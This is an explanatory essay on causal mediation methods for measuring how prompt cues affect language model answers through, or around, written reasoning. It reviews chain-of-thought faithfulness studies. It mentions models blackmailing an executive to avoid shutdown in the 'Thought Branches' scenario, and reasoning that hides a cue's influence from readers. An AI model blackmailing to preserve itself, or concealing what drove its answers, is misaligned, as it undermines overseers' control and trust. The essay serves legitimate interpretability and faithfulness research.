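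This is the double test that is rarely feasible with people. The first run does not affect the second, because running a model does not change its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Cross-world independence also holds trivially. For one question, M(0) is a single fixed value and Y(1, m) is a fixed number for each *m*, and constants are independent. The bounds shrink to a single point. The experimenter still has to assume that the inserted activation has the same effect as one the model had computed itself.

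### Sampled reasoning

The software running a language model uses random numbers to choose each piece of text. For a fixed question, the reasoning without the cue depends on the uncued prompt and one set of random numbers. The answer after a transplant depends on the cued prompt, the transplanted reasoning and another random number. If this number is drawn afresh, it will be independent of the numbers that produced the reasoning. These random numbers are the error terms in Pearl's model. Their independence follows from how the experimenter runs the software, whereas in medicine it is an assumption about nature.

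The average over transplants therefore equals the average nested counterfactual. For example, suppose that without the cue, 20% of the model's reasoning texts about the atmosphere lean toward oxygen. When an experimenter places these texts after the cued prompt, the probability of B (oxygen) is 0.70. With the other texts, it is 0.20. As in the aspirin example, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30, the value of Y(1, M(0)) in the earlier table. An experimenter can estimate it by averaging the probability of B over many transplants.

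Transplants also avoid a practical difficulty with line 3 of the proof. The formula uses the rate at which the model gives the cued answer in ordinary cued runs that contain a particular text. A text of several pages will almost never occur twice, so an experimenter can't estimate this rate from ordinary runs, but can insert the text and measure how often the cued answer follows.

Nabi and Benkeser describe "interventional" effects, which do not require cross-world independence. Each patient receives a mediator value drawn at random from those that would occur under the other treatment, rather than the value that patient would have had. Nabi and Benkeser note that these effects can be hard to interpret, because they need not describe how the treatment works, and that doctors would rarely assign anything this way. With a language model, an experimenter makes this kind of random assignment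 by transplanting a freshly sampled text. For a fixed question and independent random numbers, the average interventional and natural effects are the same.

Reusing random numbers can break the independence. Software often produces them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. If an experimenter generates the reasoning with one seed and then resets to that seed before drawing the answer, the same random number chooses both the first word of the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the model starts with one of two words with equal probability, and each word leads to a different text. With the cued prompt, the probability of B is 50% after the first text and 0% after the second, so the true average is 25%. But if low random numbers select both the first text and the answer B, the model will answer B every time it gets the first text, and the experimenter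 will measure 50%. Recording the probability of B instead of drawing an answer avoids the problem.

### What one particular run would have done

Average effects do not show what would have happened in a particular conversation. A user who received a wrong answer might ask whether the model would have given it if they had not stated their opinion. To answer this, a researcher has to decide how the random draws in the run with the opinion correspond to those in a run without it. This is called coupling the runs, and the model's probabilities do not determine which coupling to use.

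Suppose a cue raises the probability of B from 20% to 60%, lowers that of D from 60% to 20%, and leaves that of A at 20%. If the model answered A without the cue, whether it would also have answered A with the cue can depend on the order in which the software lists the options, even though that order doesn't affect their probabilities. One common way to draw an answer is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and choose the option on which a random number falls. If the software lists A first, A covers 0 to 0.2 both with and without the cue, so the same random number always gives A again. If it lists B first and A second, A covers 0.2 to 0.4 without the cue and 0.6 to 0.8 with it, so the same random number never gives A both times.

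The Gumbel-max method removes the dependence on order. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and chooses the option with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, each option is chosen with exactly its original probability. To find out what a run would have answered under another prompt, the researcher keeps the random numbers and substitutes the probabilities under that prompt. In the example, 71% of the runs that answered A without the cue would answer A with it.

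With this method, a run switches from one option to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the first. That makes the method reasonable, but it is still a convention, because the model's computation ends with the probabilities and nothing in the model gives a reason to prefer 71% over 0% or 100%. Long reasoning adds a difficulty, because once two runs differ by one word, the probabilities for the next word differ too, and the texts soon diverge even if the random numbers match.

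The total effect and the average natural effects for a question do not depend on the coupling. Each of the four cells in the earlier table uses reasoning from only one version of the prompt, so no calculation has to match a text written with the cue to one written without it. Experiments of this kind can therefore support the claim that an opinion directly raises the probability of B by 20 points. Showing that the opinion caused one particular answer also requires choosing a coupling, except in extreme cases, such as when B has no chance without the opinion.

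### When the mediator is a summary of the reasoning

Independent random numbers do not prevent confounding if the mediator leaves out part of the text. Suppose the mediator is whether the reasoning mentions the user. The cue may also prompt the model to write an argument for oxygen, and this argument may affect both whether the model mentions the user and which answer it gives.

The simplest error is to mistake the effect of the argument for the effect of mentioning the user. Suppose half the texts written with the cue contain the argument, and the model answers B after 90% of those texts and 10% of the rest. It mentions the user in 80% of the texts with the argument and 20% of those without it, but the mention has no effect on the answer. The model will still answer B after 74% of the texts that mention the user and 26% of those that do not. A researcher who compared these figures would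 wrongly conclude that the mention raises the rate of B answers by 48 percentage points.

Adjusting for the argument would correct this comparison, but the data still could not determine the natural effects. Y(1, M(0)) is now the outcome when the cue is present and the model mentions the user only if it would have done so without the cue. The argument therefore has to take its value with the cue when it influences the answer, and its value without the cue when it influences the mention. Steen and Vansteelandt call a variable in this position a recanting witness, comparing it to a witness who gives a statement for one path and retracts it for another. They credit the idea to *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005). If the graph contains every common cause, data can determine the effect along a chosen set of paths only if there is no recanting witness, even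 if the errors are independent.

The missing information is how often the argument would appear with the cue in runs where it would not appear without the cue. That frequency depends on how the random draws are coupled, so the arbitrary choice of coupling affects the average as well as single runs. Andrews and Didelez list assumptions that could supply this information, such as linear relationships between all the variables, but there is no obvious reason why the words of an argument and the choice of an answer would be linearly related.

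Using the whole text as the mediator solves the problem because it leaves out no part of the reasoning, but the result no longer shows which feature of the text mattered. The problem also doesn't arise in a single forward pass, even if the mediator is only one of many activations. The experimenter can compute every other activation both with and without the cue, so their joint behavior is fully known.

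### Re-reading a transplanted text

Even transplanting the whole text does not hold everything about the reasoning fixed. A model's activations for each word depend on all the earlier text, including the prompt, so the model computes new activations when an experimenter places the finished text after a different prompt. In the atmosphere example, the model would now process the sentence "nitrogen makes up most of the air" after reading that the user believes the answer is oxygen. This cue can change the activations for that sentence and, through them, the answer. Because the words have not changed, the experiment counts this influence as part of the direct effect.

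Let S(*a*, *m*) be the activations the model computes for text *m* after prompt version *a*. An ordinary transplant places the text M(0) after the cued prompt, so the model computes the activations S(1, M(0)). An experimenter with access to the model's internals could instead copy the original activations, S(0, M(0)), along with the text. Suppose the probability of B is 0.10 without the cue, 0.30 after an ordinary transplant and 0.18 when the experimenter also copies the activations. The ordinary transplant gives a natural direct effect of 20 percentage points. Of these, 8 remain when the activations for the reasoning are held at their original values, and the other 12 depend on the cue changing those activations.

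Both calculations are correct, but they use different mediators. People who monitor a model usually see only its text, and none of this influence changes that text, so they would count all 20 points as direct. A developer who wants to know whether the cue affects the model while it processes its reasoning would count 12 of those points as mediated, but an ordinary transplant can't separate them from the other 8.

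## Which experiments can be run on a language model but not on a person?

Imai and colleagues describe three designs for experiments on a mediator. In the table, a unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient in a medical trial or a question put to a language model.

| Design | What the experimenter does | What the average indirect effect requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single-experiment | Randomizes the treatment, then records the mediator and the outcome | Among units with the same treatment and background, the mediator is as good as random |
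| Parallel | Adds a separate group in which both the treatment and the mediator are random | Consistency, and no interaction between treatment and mediator in any unit |
| Crossover | Gives each unit one treatment and records the mediator, then gives it the other treatment with the mediator held at the recorded value | Consistency, and no carry-over from the first treatment to the second |

Consistency means that a mediator value set by the experimenter acts like the same value arising by itself.

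The single-experiment design is the most common, but its assumption is hard to defend. Imai and colleagues discuss a study in which a negative news story about a Latino immigrant made readers more anxious and more opposed to immigration. The anxiety may have caused the opposition, but people who are easily made anxious may also oppose immigration for other reasons. Imai and colleagues simulated a population consistent with the study's data, in which the total indirect effect was 0.301. Without the extra assumption, the single-experiment design could only place this effect between −0.175 and 0.825. The parallel design narrowed the range to 0.090 to 0.693, enough to show that the effect is positive.

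The parallel design gives an exact figure only if the experimenter can rule out interaction. For a language model, no interaction means that the user's opinion raises the probability of the cued answer by the same amount regardless of the reasoning. This assumption fails in the atmosphere example, where the opinion added 20 percentage points after ordinary reasoning and 50 after reasoning that the opinion had altered.

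The crossover design allows the treatment and mediator to interact. A unit that starts without the treatment supplies Y(0, M(0)) and then Y(1, M(0)). A unit that starts with it supplies Y(1, M(1)) and then Y(0, M(1)). These are the four cells of the earlier table. The difficulty with people is carry-over, because someone may judge the second condition by comparison with the first.

A language model avoids carry-over between runs if each run starts with a fresh context containing only the current prompt. Asking both versions of a question in one conversation would reintroduce carry-over, as would a memory feature that stores notes about the user. The model must also stay the same throughout, so an update by the provider partway through would spoil the comparison. Imai and colleagues suggest a partial test for people, in which the mediator is left uncontrolled for some participants in the second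 period. If there is no carry-over, their results should match those of participants who received the same treatment first. The equivalent for a language model is to rerun some of the ordinary prompts at the end of the experiment.

The closest human experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss uses résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under stereotypically white or Black names. Because they chose the qualifications themselves, the difference in callbacks was a controlled direct effect of the name. Imai and colleagues propose starting with the real résumés of Black applicants and sending each one both unchanged and under a white-sounding name. The qualifications then keep their natural values, and sending the two versions to different employers prevents carry-over. In a transplant, the written reasoning corresponds to the résumé and the cue to the name.

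### The transplant, step by step

1. **Build matched prompts.** Write two versions of each question that differ only in the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter, drawn at random from the options the model did not choose without the cue.
2. **Sample the reasoning.** Run each version many times, say 30, in fresh contexts. Save each text up to the point where the answer begins.
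3. **Score all four combinations.** Place every saved text after both versions of the prompt, and record the probability of the cued answer.
4. **Average within each question.** The averages over the 30 texts give the four cells for that question, and the effects follow from them.
5. **Average over questions and bootstrap.** To find the margin of error, have a computer draw a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average effects. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

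With 200 questions, this procedure requires 12,000 reasoning texts and 24,000 scorings. Each scoring takes little compute, because the model only reads the text and produces one set of probabilities. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses 10,000 bootstrap draws, with a standard correction for bias and skew. The bootstrap should draw whole questions rather than individual texts, because texts about the same question resemble one another. Treating all 12,000 as independent would make the interval too narrow.

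The procedure measures direct effects more precisely than indirect ones. For a direct effect, the same text appears on both sides of the comparison, so if one text happens to favor oxygen strongly, much of its influence cancels out. Measuring an indirect effect involves comparing two different sets of texts, so chance differences between them remain. Sampling more texts per question reduces this noise.

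Experimenters often keep only the questions on which the cue changed the model's answer, because on the others there is little total effect to split into direct and mediated parts. But if they use the same runs to select questions and estimate effects, they will overestimate the total effect, because some of the answers will have changed by chance. Estimating the effects from new runs avoids this.

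### Controls

A user's opinion names an answer, but it also makes the prompt longer and more conversational, and either change could affect the model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding any opinion seemed to make models more likely to answer "No". One remedy is to add a neutral sentence of similar length to the version without the opinion, such as "I have been thinking about this question for a while." The comparison then measures the effect of the opinion rather than of an extra sentence.

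A sham transplant puts reasoning back after the same version of the prompt that produced it. The answers should match those of uninterrupted runs. If they don't, the procedure is changing them. For example, the software may have left out the marker that ends the reasoning, or split the text into different tokens from those the model generated.

Reasoning often ends by stating the answer. Suppose the reasoning makes a vague case for oxygen and then concludes, "So the answer is B." The model might give B a probability of 98% with or without the cue, because it only has to repeat the letter. If the experimenter removes that last sentence, the probability might be 70% with the cue and 45% without it. The direct effect for this reasoning is therefore zero with the sentence and 25 points without it.

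The figures for the complete and shortened texts are both correct, but for different mediators. The complete text shows whether the model departs from its stated conclusion, while the shortened one shows whether the argument alone would have led to the same answer. If the answer appears early, the experimenter can remove just that sentence or cut everything from that point on. Removing the sentence can leave a gap in the argument, whereas cutting the rest avoids the gap but makes the model answer before it would have finished reasoning. Reporting results for both the complete and the shortened texts shows how much the estimate depends on including the stated answer.

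### Two copies of the cue

Robins and Richardson introduced separable effects, which describe the same experiment without nested counterfactuals. Robins and colleagues use cigarettes as an example. Suppose nicotine affects the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of cigarettes affect the risk but not blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a smoker's exposure to the other components but a nonsmoker's blood pressure. Their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)), although nobody set their blood pressure directly.

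A trial of quitting smoking includes only people exposed to both nicotine and the other components of cigarettes, or to neither. The mediation formula uses these two groups to predict the heart attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can test the prediction by assigning people to smoke them. A full trial would have four groups, one for each combination of nicotine and the other components. Breum and colleagues note that identifying separable effects does not require cross-world independence, because every outcome now belongs to a group that could exist.

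For a language model, the two components are the copy of the cue in the prompt while the model writes its reasoning and the copy in the prompt when it chooses its answer. An ordinary run contains both copies or neither. A transplant can include one without the other, so the four possible combinations are the four groups of the trial.

*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) examines a weakness of separable effects in medicine. For the effect of nicotine to count as an indirect effect, nicotine must affect the heart only through blood pressure in every individual, and the other components must not change anyone's blood pressure. A trial can check these conditions only on average, so it can miss opposite effects that cancel out across people. Chen and Lin show that if the conditions hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can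 be nonzero even when no individual has a complete path from the treatment through the mediator to the outcome.

A transplant meets both conditions for every question. The answering-stage copy can't affect the reasoning, which the model has already written. The reasoning-stage copy is gone when the model answers, so it can affect the answer only through the written reasoning. The separable effects are therefore the same as the natural effects.

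### Hiding the cue from the answer

Another way to remove the answering-stage copy is to leave the cue in the prompt but block the model's access to it during answering. Language models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier positions in the text into the computation at the current one. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can mask chosen positions by giving them zero attention weight. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for making answers depend on the written reasoning, masks the entire instruction at every layer while the model generates its answer. To measure the effect of a cue, an experimenter would mask only the cue and leave the question visible.

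Masking the instruction differs from an ordinary transplant because it keeps the activations that the model computed for the reasoning while the instruction was visible. These activations can still carry information about the instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that if they deleted the instruction instead, the model would compute new activations from the reasoning alone. In the earlier example with copied activations, masking the cue only from the answer would not remove the 12 of 20 points that depended on the cue changing the reasoning's activations.

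The cue can also reach the answer through other words in the prompt. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, describes how the positions between a question and an answer act as relays, taking in the question's content and passing it on to the answer. Masking the question from the answer therefore measures only what direct access to the question adds to the information that arrives through relays.

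*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows that a single attention mask can mislead. In one of its tasks, a model passes information from one position in the prompt to a later colon. The model kept the correct answer in 99.7% of cases when the researchers stopped the colon from attending to that position, and in 90.6% when they stopped only the positions in between from attending to it. When they blocked both routes, the figure fell to 25.3%. Someone who had tried only the first mask would have concluded that the colon made almost no use of the information.

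The position of the cue matters for the same reason. In most language models, a word's activations do not depend on later text, so a cue at the start of the prompt can affect the activations for every word of the question. If the cue comes at the end, fewer words before the reasoning can pass on its influence. An ordinary transplant avoids the problem because its prompt does not contain the cue.

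### Replacing the reasoning with filler

A simpler experiment measures a controlled direct effect by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as three dots, after both versions of the prompt. In the atmosphere example, the probability of B might be 55% with the cue and dots and 25% with the dots alone. The controlled direct effect would then be 30 points, compared with a natural direct effect of 20. The user's opinion could matter more after the dots because no written argument for nitrogen would counter it. The result would describe a model that skips its reasoning, as it did when Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off.

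*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* keeps the cue in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes when filler (three dots) replaces the reasoning. This shows whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't measure the cue's direct effect, which would also require the model's answer when the dots follow the uncued prompt.

Filler may not be neutral either, because extra positions give the model more room for computation even if the text contains no information. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines how meaningless filler helps Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. A long row of dots could therefore give a different controlled direct effect from three dots.

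Wang and colleagues use "controlled direct effect" for a test that keeps the model's own reasoning and changes the question. But under the definitions used here, the test measures a natural direct effect if the experimenter averages over the reasoning the model normally writes for the original question.

### Does planted reasoning act like the model's own?

Transplants remove the need to assume no carry-over or no interaction, but they still depend on consistency. Imai and colleagues say that without it, the second experiment in the parallel design "provides no information about causal mechanisms". With people, consistency often requires that they not notice the manipulation. Imai and colleagues describe a bargaining experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the brain. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether they were receiving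 the pulses.

For a language model, part of the assumption is true by construction, because the probabilities for the next piece of text depend on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. If an experimenter inserts exactly what the model would have written after the same prompt, in the same format, the probabilities will be the same apart from rounding, so a sham transplant should have no effect.

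The harder case is a text that the model would almost never have written after the new prompt. Suppose an experimenter takes reasoning that contains "the user thinks it is oxygen" and places it after a prompt in which the user gives no opinion. The model might ignore the sentence or treat it as a mistake. Reasoning written without the user's opinion usually fits better after a prompt that includes it, because models often fail to mention a cue even when it is there. Estimates of Y(1, M(0)) and the natural direct effect are therefore often more trustworthy than estimates of Y(0, M(1)) and the natural indirect effect.

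Models do not seem to notice most changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open models in half of the cases and asked the models whether it had been changed. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that changes were possible, and even then they did only modestly better, often not significantly so. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly above chance.

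In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to locate it. The models rarely found deleted or paraphrased steps, but they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. The tests measure only what models report, and a model could respond differently to planted text without reporting anything unusual.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on behavior in *Thought Branches*. In one of their scenarios, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding sentences to the reasoning that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They obtained these sentences in two ways:

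- **Insertion.** They wrote the sentences themselves, or took them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run.
- **Resampling.** They had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the chosen point, and kept continuations whose next sentence had the intended meaning.

The inserted sentences had near-zero effects on the rate of blackmail, even when the same model had written them. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100%. A second scenario, in which the model could report misconduct, showed the same pattern. Macar and colleagues chose the points in the reasoning that most influenced the outcome, but found similar results at random points.

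They attribute the difference to fit, because inserted sentences often seem out of place and the model ignores or soon overrides them. Their measurements of the text right around each added sentence suggest that overriding matters more than ignoring. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as resampled ones (67.4%). Most handwritten sentences changed what the model wrote next, but the change usually didn't last. Resampled sentences may also be more specific to the plan, so the experiment does not isolate fit as the cause.

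These results are compatible with consistency for exact texts, because a particular sentence in a particular place has the same effect whether the model or an experimenter put it there. But they show that "a sentence expressing doubt" covers more than one mediator value, and these values can have different effects. Experiments that insert a handwritten sentence of a given type can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of similar sentences that the model writes itself.

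Transplanting a complete text is a milder intervention than inserting a sentence, because each sentence still follows the ones it originally followed and only the cue in the prompt has changed. Macar and colleagues use transplants themselves to study hinted questions. But if the model gives less weight to transplanted reasoning that was written without the cue, it will probably rely more on the prompt, including the user's opinion. The natural direct effect will then look too large and the total indirect effect too small.

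Experimenters can check for this problem by comparing the probability the model assigns to each text after the two versions of the prompt. Suppose a text has 300 tokens and the new prompt lowers the natural log probability by an average of 0.01 per token. The whole text is then about one twentieth as likely as it was after the original prompt, which is not very strange for a text of that length. A single sentence that becomes thousands of times less likely is more worrying. If the direct effect is much larger for texts containing such sentences, the poor fit between text and prompt may be responsible.

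### What outsiders cannot do

Providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning and the probabilities of possible answers. Anyone who can send prompts can still measure the total effect by adding and removing the cue. But transplanting reasoning requires being able to see it and to supply the text that the model continues from. Napa and colleagues had to exclude proprietary frontier models for lack of this access, although they suspected that these models would be the best at detecting changes. Masking and activation patching also require access to the model's internals.

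Pasting reasoning into the user's message is a poor substitute for fixing the model's own reasoning. The model would treat the pasted text as something the user had said, and might write new hidden reasoning before answering. The cue could then affect the mediator again. If the provider shows a summary of the reasoning, an outsider can record it and use the single-experiment design. But reasoning left out of the summary can influence both the summary and the answer, so the design's assumption that nothing confounds the two is unlikely to hold.

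If a model's answer probabilities are hidden but users can supply its reasoning, an experimenter can still estimate them by drawing many answers after each reasoning text and counting how often the cued answer appears. With 100 draws and a true probability of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it requires paying for more draws.

Imai and colleagues propose encouraging subjects to change a mediator that experimenters can't set directly. For example, researchers might try to raise people's anxiety by asking them to write about a frightening event. An outsider could instruct a closed model to consider every option before answering. But this design requires the instruction to affect the answer only through the reasoning, which is doubtful because the instruction is still in the prompt when the model answers. The outsider would also need to know whether the model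 had followed the instruction, which they can't check because the reasoning is hidden.

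## How much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning?

Researchers can run transplants on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, estimates the natural direct and indirect effects of three cues on five such models. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b, answered 2,376 school science questions from ARC-Easy, 500 more science questions from OpenbookQA, and 229 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B answered only the OpenbookQA and StrategyQA questions.

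- **Professor.** The prompt opens with the sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors a certain letter.
- **Metadata.** The letter appears in XML, a markup format, attached to the question.
- **Black squares.** The prompt contains four solved examples in which black squares mark the right option. In the new question, they mark the cued option.

As defined earlier, the natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) and the natural indirect effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), both averaged over questions.

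The models always generated the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one text. Zaman and Srivastava wanted to know whether a cue can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, so they analyzed only texts that didn't mention the cue.

| Cue | Larger effect | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Varies | Direct in gemma-3-4b on ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA; indirect in Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA |
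| Metadata | Usually direct | Indirect effect is negative in Qwen-3-32B on both sets |
| Black squares | Usually indirect | No estimate for Llama-3-8B on two sets, because most of its texts were empty |

With the professor cue, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three small models on all three sets, for Llama-3.3-70B on both of its sets, and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. In these cases, the professor's opinion affected answers partly through written reasoning that didn't mention it.

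One printed example is a question about what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a cue, the model wrote that the path must be complete and chose "closed". When the metadata pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and concluded that it must be open. A careful reader could spot the bad argument but would find no sign of the metadata.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata works directly because it gives the answer away, so the model can adopt it and write a justification. The black squares are subtler, and the model may use them while working through the question. Their test supports this contrast. It replaced the reasoning with three dots on questions where a model had followed a cue without acknowledging it. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer on only 1 of 471 OpenbookQA questions with metadata, while Qwen-3-32B changed its answer on 47 of 65 with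 black squares.

The negative indirect effects in Qwen-3-32B mean that the reasoning it wrote with the metadata made the cued answer less likely when placed after the plain question. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning of such models may suppress the cue. These effects can't be very large, however, because the cued answer was always one the model had not chosen, so it usually started with a low probability. If it started at 5%, the reasoning could lower it by at most 5 percentage points, whereas the direct path could raise it by up to 95.

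They also measured the summed probability of the other options, and there the indirect effect was more often the larger one. They interpret this as reasoning that works by ruling out alternatives. But if a model gave all its probability to the option letters, a 30-point rise for the cued answer would always mean a 30-point fall for the others combined. The two measures can differ only when the model gives some probability to text that isn't an option letter, so the difference may reflect the answer format more than the reasoning.

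### Which questions the estimates describe

Neither formula uses Y(1, M(1)), the probability in an ordinary run with the cue, although the researchers had already generated those runs. Without this probability, the total effect and the interaction are unknown, so the estimates can show that some of the effect passes through the reasoning, but not what share.

Keeping only texts that don't mention the cue can also bias the estimate of the indirect effect, because the cue affects whether a text mentions it. Suppose a professor's opinion raises the probability of the cued answer by 50 points on each of 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model writes that the professor favors the cued answer and follows this advice, so the whole effect passes through the reasoning. On the other 40, it doesn't mention the professor and the whole effect is direct. An analysis of only those 40 questions would find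 no indirect effect, even though 60% of the overall effect passes through the reasoning. With different numbers, the restriction could exaggerate the indirect effect instead.

The restriction does not invalidate the estimates for the questions that remain. Each prompt produced only one text, so every question has a fixed pair of texts and well-defined effects. But the remaining questions differ between models and cues. No questions remained for Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA with the professor cue, because every text contained words related to the cue.

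The results also depend on what counts as a mention of the cue. In another part of the study, a grader model classified 55 of the 84 answers that Qwen-3-32B had switched in that test as not acknowledging the cue. The grader required a statement that the professor had influenced the answer, so a text could name the professor and still be classified this way. In a sample of 100 texts across models, the grader found only 31% of the acknowledgments that human readers found.

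The paper does not state whether the mediation analysis was also limited to questions on which the cue changed the answer. Its other tests were limited this way, and the exclusions for lack of data suggest that this one was too. If so, the cues are being compared on very differently selected sets of questions. Metadata switched gemma-3-4b to the cued answer on 2,282 of the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, but black squares did so on only 69.

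When a cue changes so few answers, many of the changes may be unrelated to the answer it suggests. Any change to a prompt can alter the model's reasoning and lead it to a different answer. About a third of these arbitrary switches would land on the cued answer in a four-option question, because the researchers chose it at random from the three options the model had not picked, while all of them would in a yes/no question. With black squares, the three small models switched to the cued answer on 3% to 4% of ARC-Easy questions but on 18% to 35% of the yes/no questions in StrategyQA. Arbitrary switching would tend to produce this gap, though differences in difficulty could also explain it.

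Such a change passes through the reasoning, so selecting these questions would inflate the indirect effect of the black squares. A simple check would be to count how often the squares moved the answer to an unmarked option.

Some of the switches corrected the model's mistakes, because the researchers chose the cued answer without regard to whether it was true. In three of the four printed examples, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. In one of these, about fossilized wood in an Arizona desert, the professor cue changed the model's answer for the ancient environment from "desert" to "forest". The estimates therefore mix sycophantic agreement with useful correction.

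Keeping only cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the cue may increase the share of corrections. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every Claude model tested, along with twenty other models, disclosed wrong cues more reliably than right ones.

In all four printed examples, the reasoning also ends by stating an answer. If the researchers transplanted these texts whole, part of the indirect effect could come from the model repeating the stated letter. The large direct effects of metadata would then be more striking, because the metadata would have changed the answer even after the reasoning had stated a different one.

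### Patching the reasoning's activations

A cue works through the reasoning only if it changes the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, examined the second step with activation patching. They gave a model a prompt containing reasoning and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from a prompt without reasoning. Δ_cot is the resulting drop in the log probability of a reference answer.

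Patching can disrupt a model wherever it is done. The researchers therefore also patched equally many random positions outside the reasoning and averaged the drop over several draws, which gives the control term Δ_ctrl. Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for that layer is:

CMI = (Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

The index is zero if the control drop is larger than the reasoning drop or if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001. Its denominator is always at least 0.001. If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 0.6 and the control patches lower it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is called bypass.

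The index is not a share of any effect. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, although patching the reasoning then lowers the answer's probability by only 0.6%, compared with 45% in the first case. If both drops are 2, the index is zero, which counts as complete bypass, even though patching the reasoning lowers the probability by 86%.

On 20 StrategyQA questions, the average over layers ranged from 0 in Qwen3-4B to 0.123 in Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. It was 0.082 in Phi-4-mini-reasoning but only 0.0065 in the much larger phi-4. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller model's training in reasoning, but the comparison involves only one pair of models. The table of results also has some errors, such as identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column.

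A low average can also occur in a model that relies heavily on the reasoning. Early layers may copy information from the reasoning to other positions, so that patching the reasoning in later layers has no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value therefore does not necessarily mean the model bypassed the reasoning.

A more basic problem is that the models did not write the reasoning. For StrategyQA, it consisted of facts, subquestions and evidence from the dataset. For ten questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA dataset, it was only the phrase "Let's think step by step." The paper reports an almost complete bypass of the reasoning on these questions, but that phrase contains no argument the models could have used.

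The arithmetic problems did include worked solutions, which also came from the dataset. DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, had an index of zero on five of the 20 problems and 0.868 on another. This suggests that a model's reliance on supplied text can vary widely between questions. However, none of these tests varied a cue, so they do not measure how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning.

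### Editing a checklist or a program trace

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested the same step by editing reasoning instead of activations. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul et al., 2024) had also treated reasoning as a mediator, but ordinary reasoning has no fixed rule for what the answer should be after an edit. Somov and colleagues therefore had twelve open models fill in a structure that determines the answer, such as a grading checklist.

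In one chemistry example, a model marked seven checklist items as true and gave the student 7 points. When the researchers changed one item to false and asked for the grade again, the model gave 6. In a programming example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the sum. For an input of 3, the correct trace has an intermediate value of 4 and a final result of 8. The researchers changed the 4 to 7, so a model that follows the edited trace should answer 14.

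The table shows how often four Qwen-3 models gave the answer implied by the structure, before and after an edit. It also shows how often they predicted a program's output correctly when asked to write the trace first.

| Qwen-3 model | Programs: correct | Programs: before → after edit | Grading: before → after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 26% | 26% → 26% | 44% → 26% |
| 8B | 46% | 55% → 35% | 63% → 71% |
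| 32B | 55% | 66% → 27% | 85% → 86% |
| 235B | 71% | 74% → 17% | 83% → 83% |

The larger models followed edited checklists well, but the 235B model followed edited program traces least often. Somov and colleagues explain that a grade depends on adding up the checklist items, whereas a capable model can work out a program's output from the code and ignore the trace. Models could also answer a fact-checking task directly, with an average accuracy of 82% without any checklist. When Qwen-3 8B used a checklist, its verdict matched the checklist in 72% of cases before an edit but only 41% afterward.

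Ignoring an edit is not always a failure, however. The example function does return 8, so a model that answers 8 has disregarded a false trace. Somov and colleagues told the models to follow the structure even when it contradicted the rest of the prompt, to test whether clearer instructions would help. For Qwen-3 8B on programs, the share of answers that followed the edit rose only from 35% to 37%.

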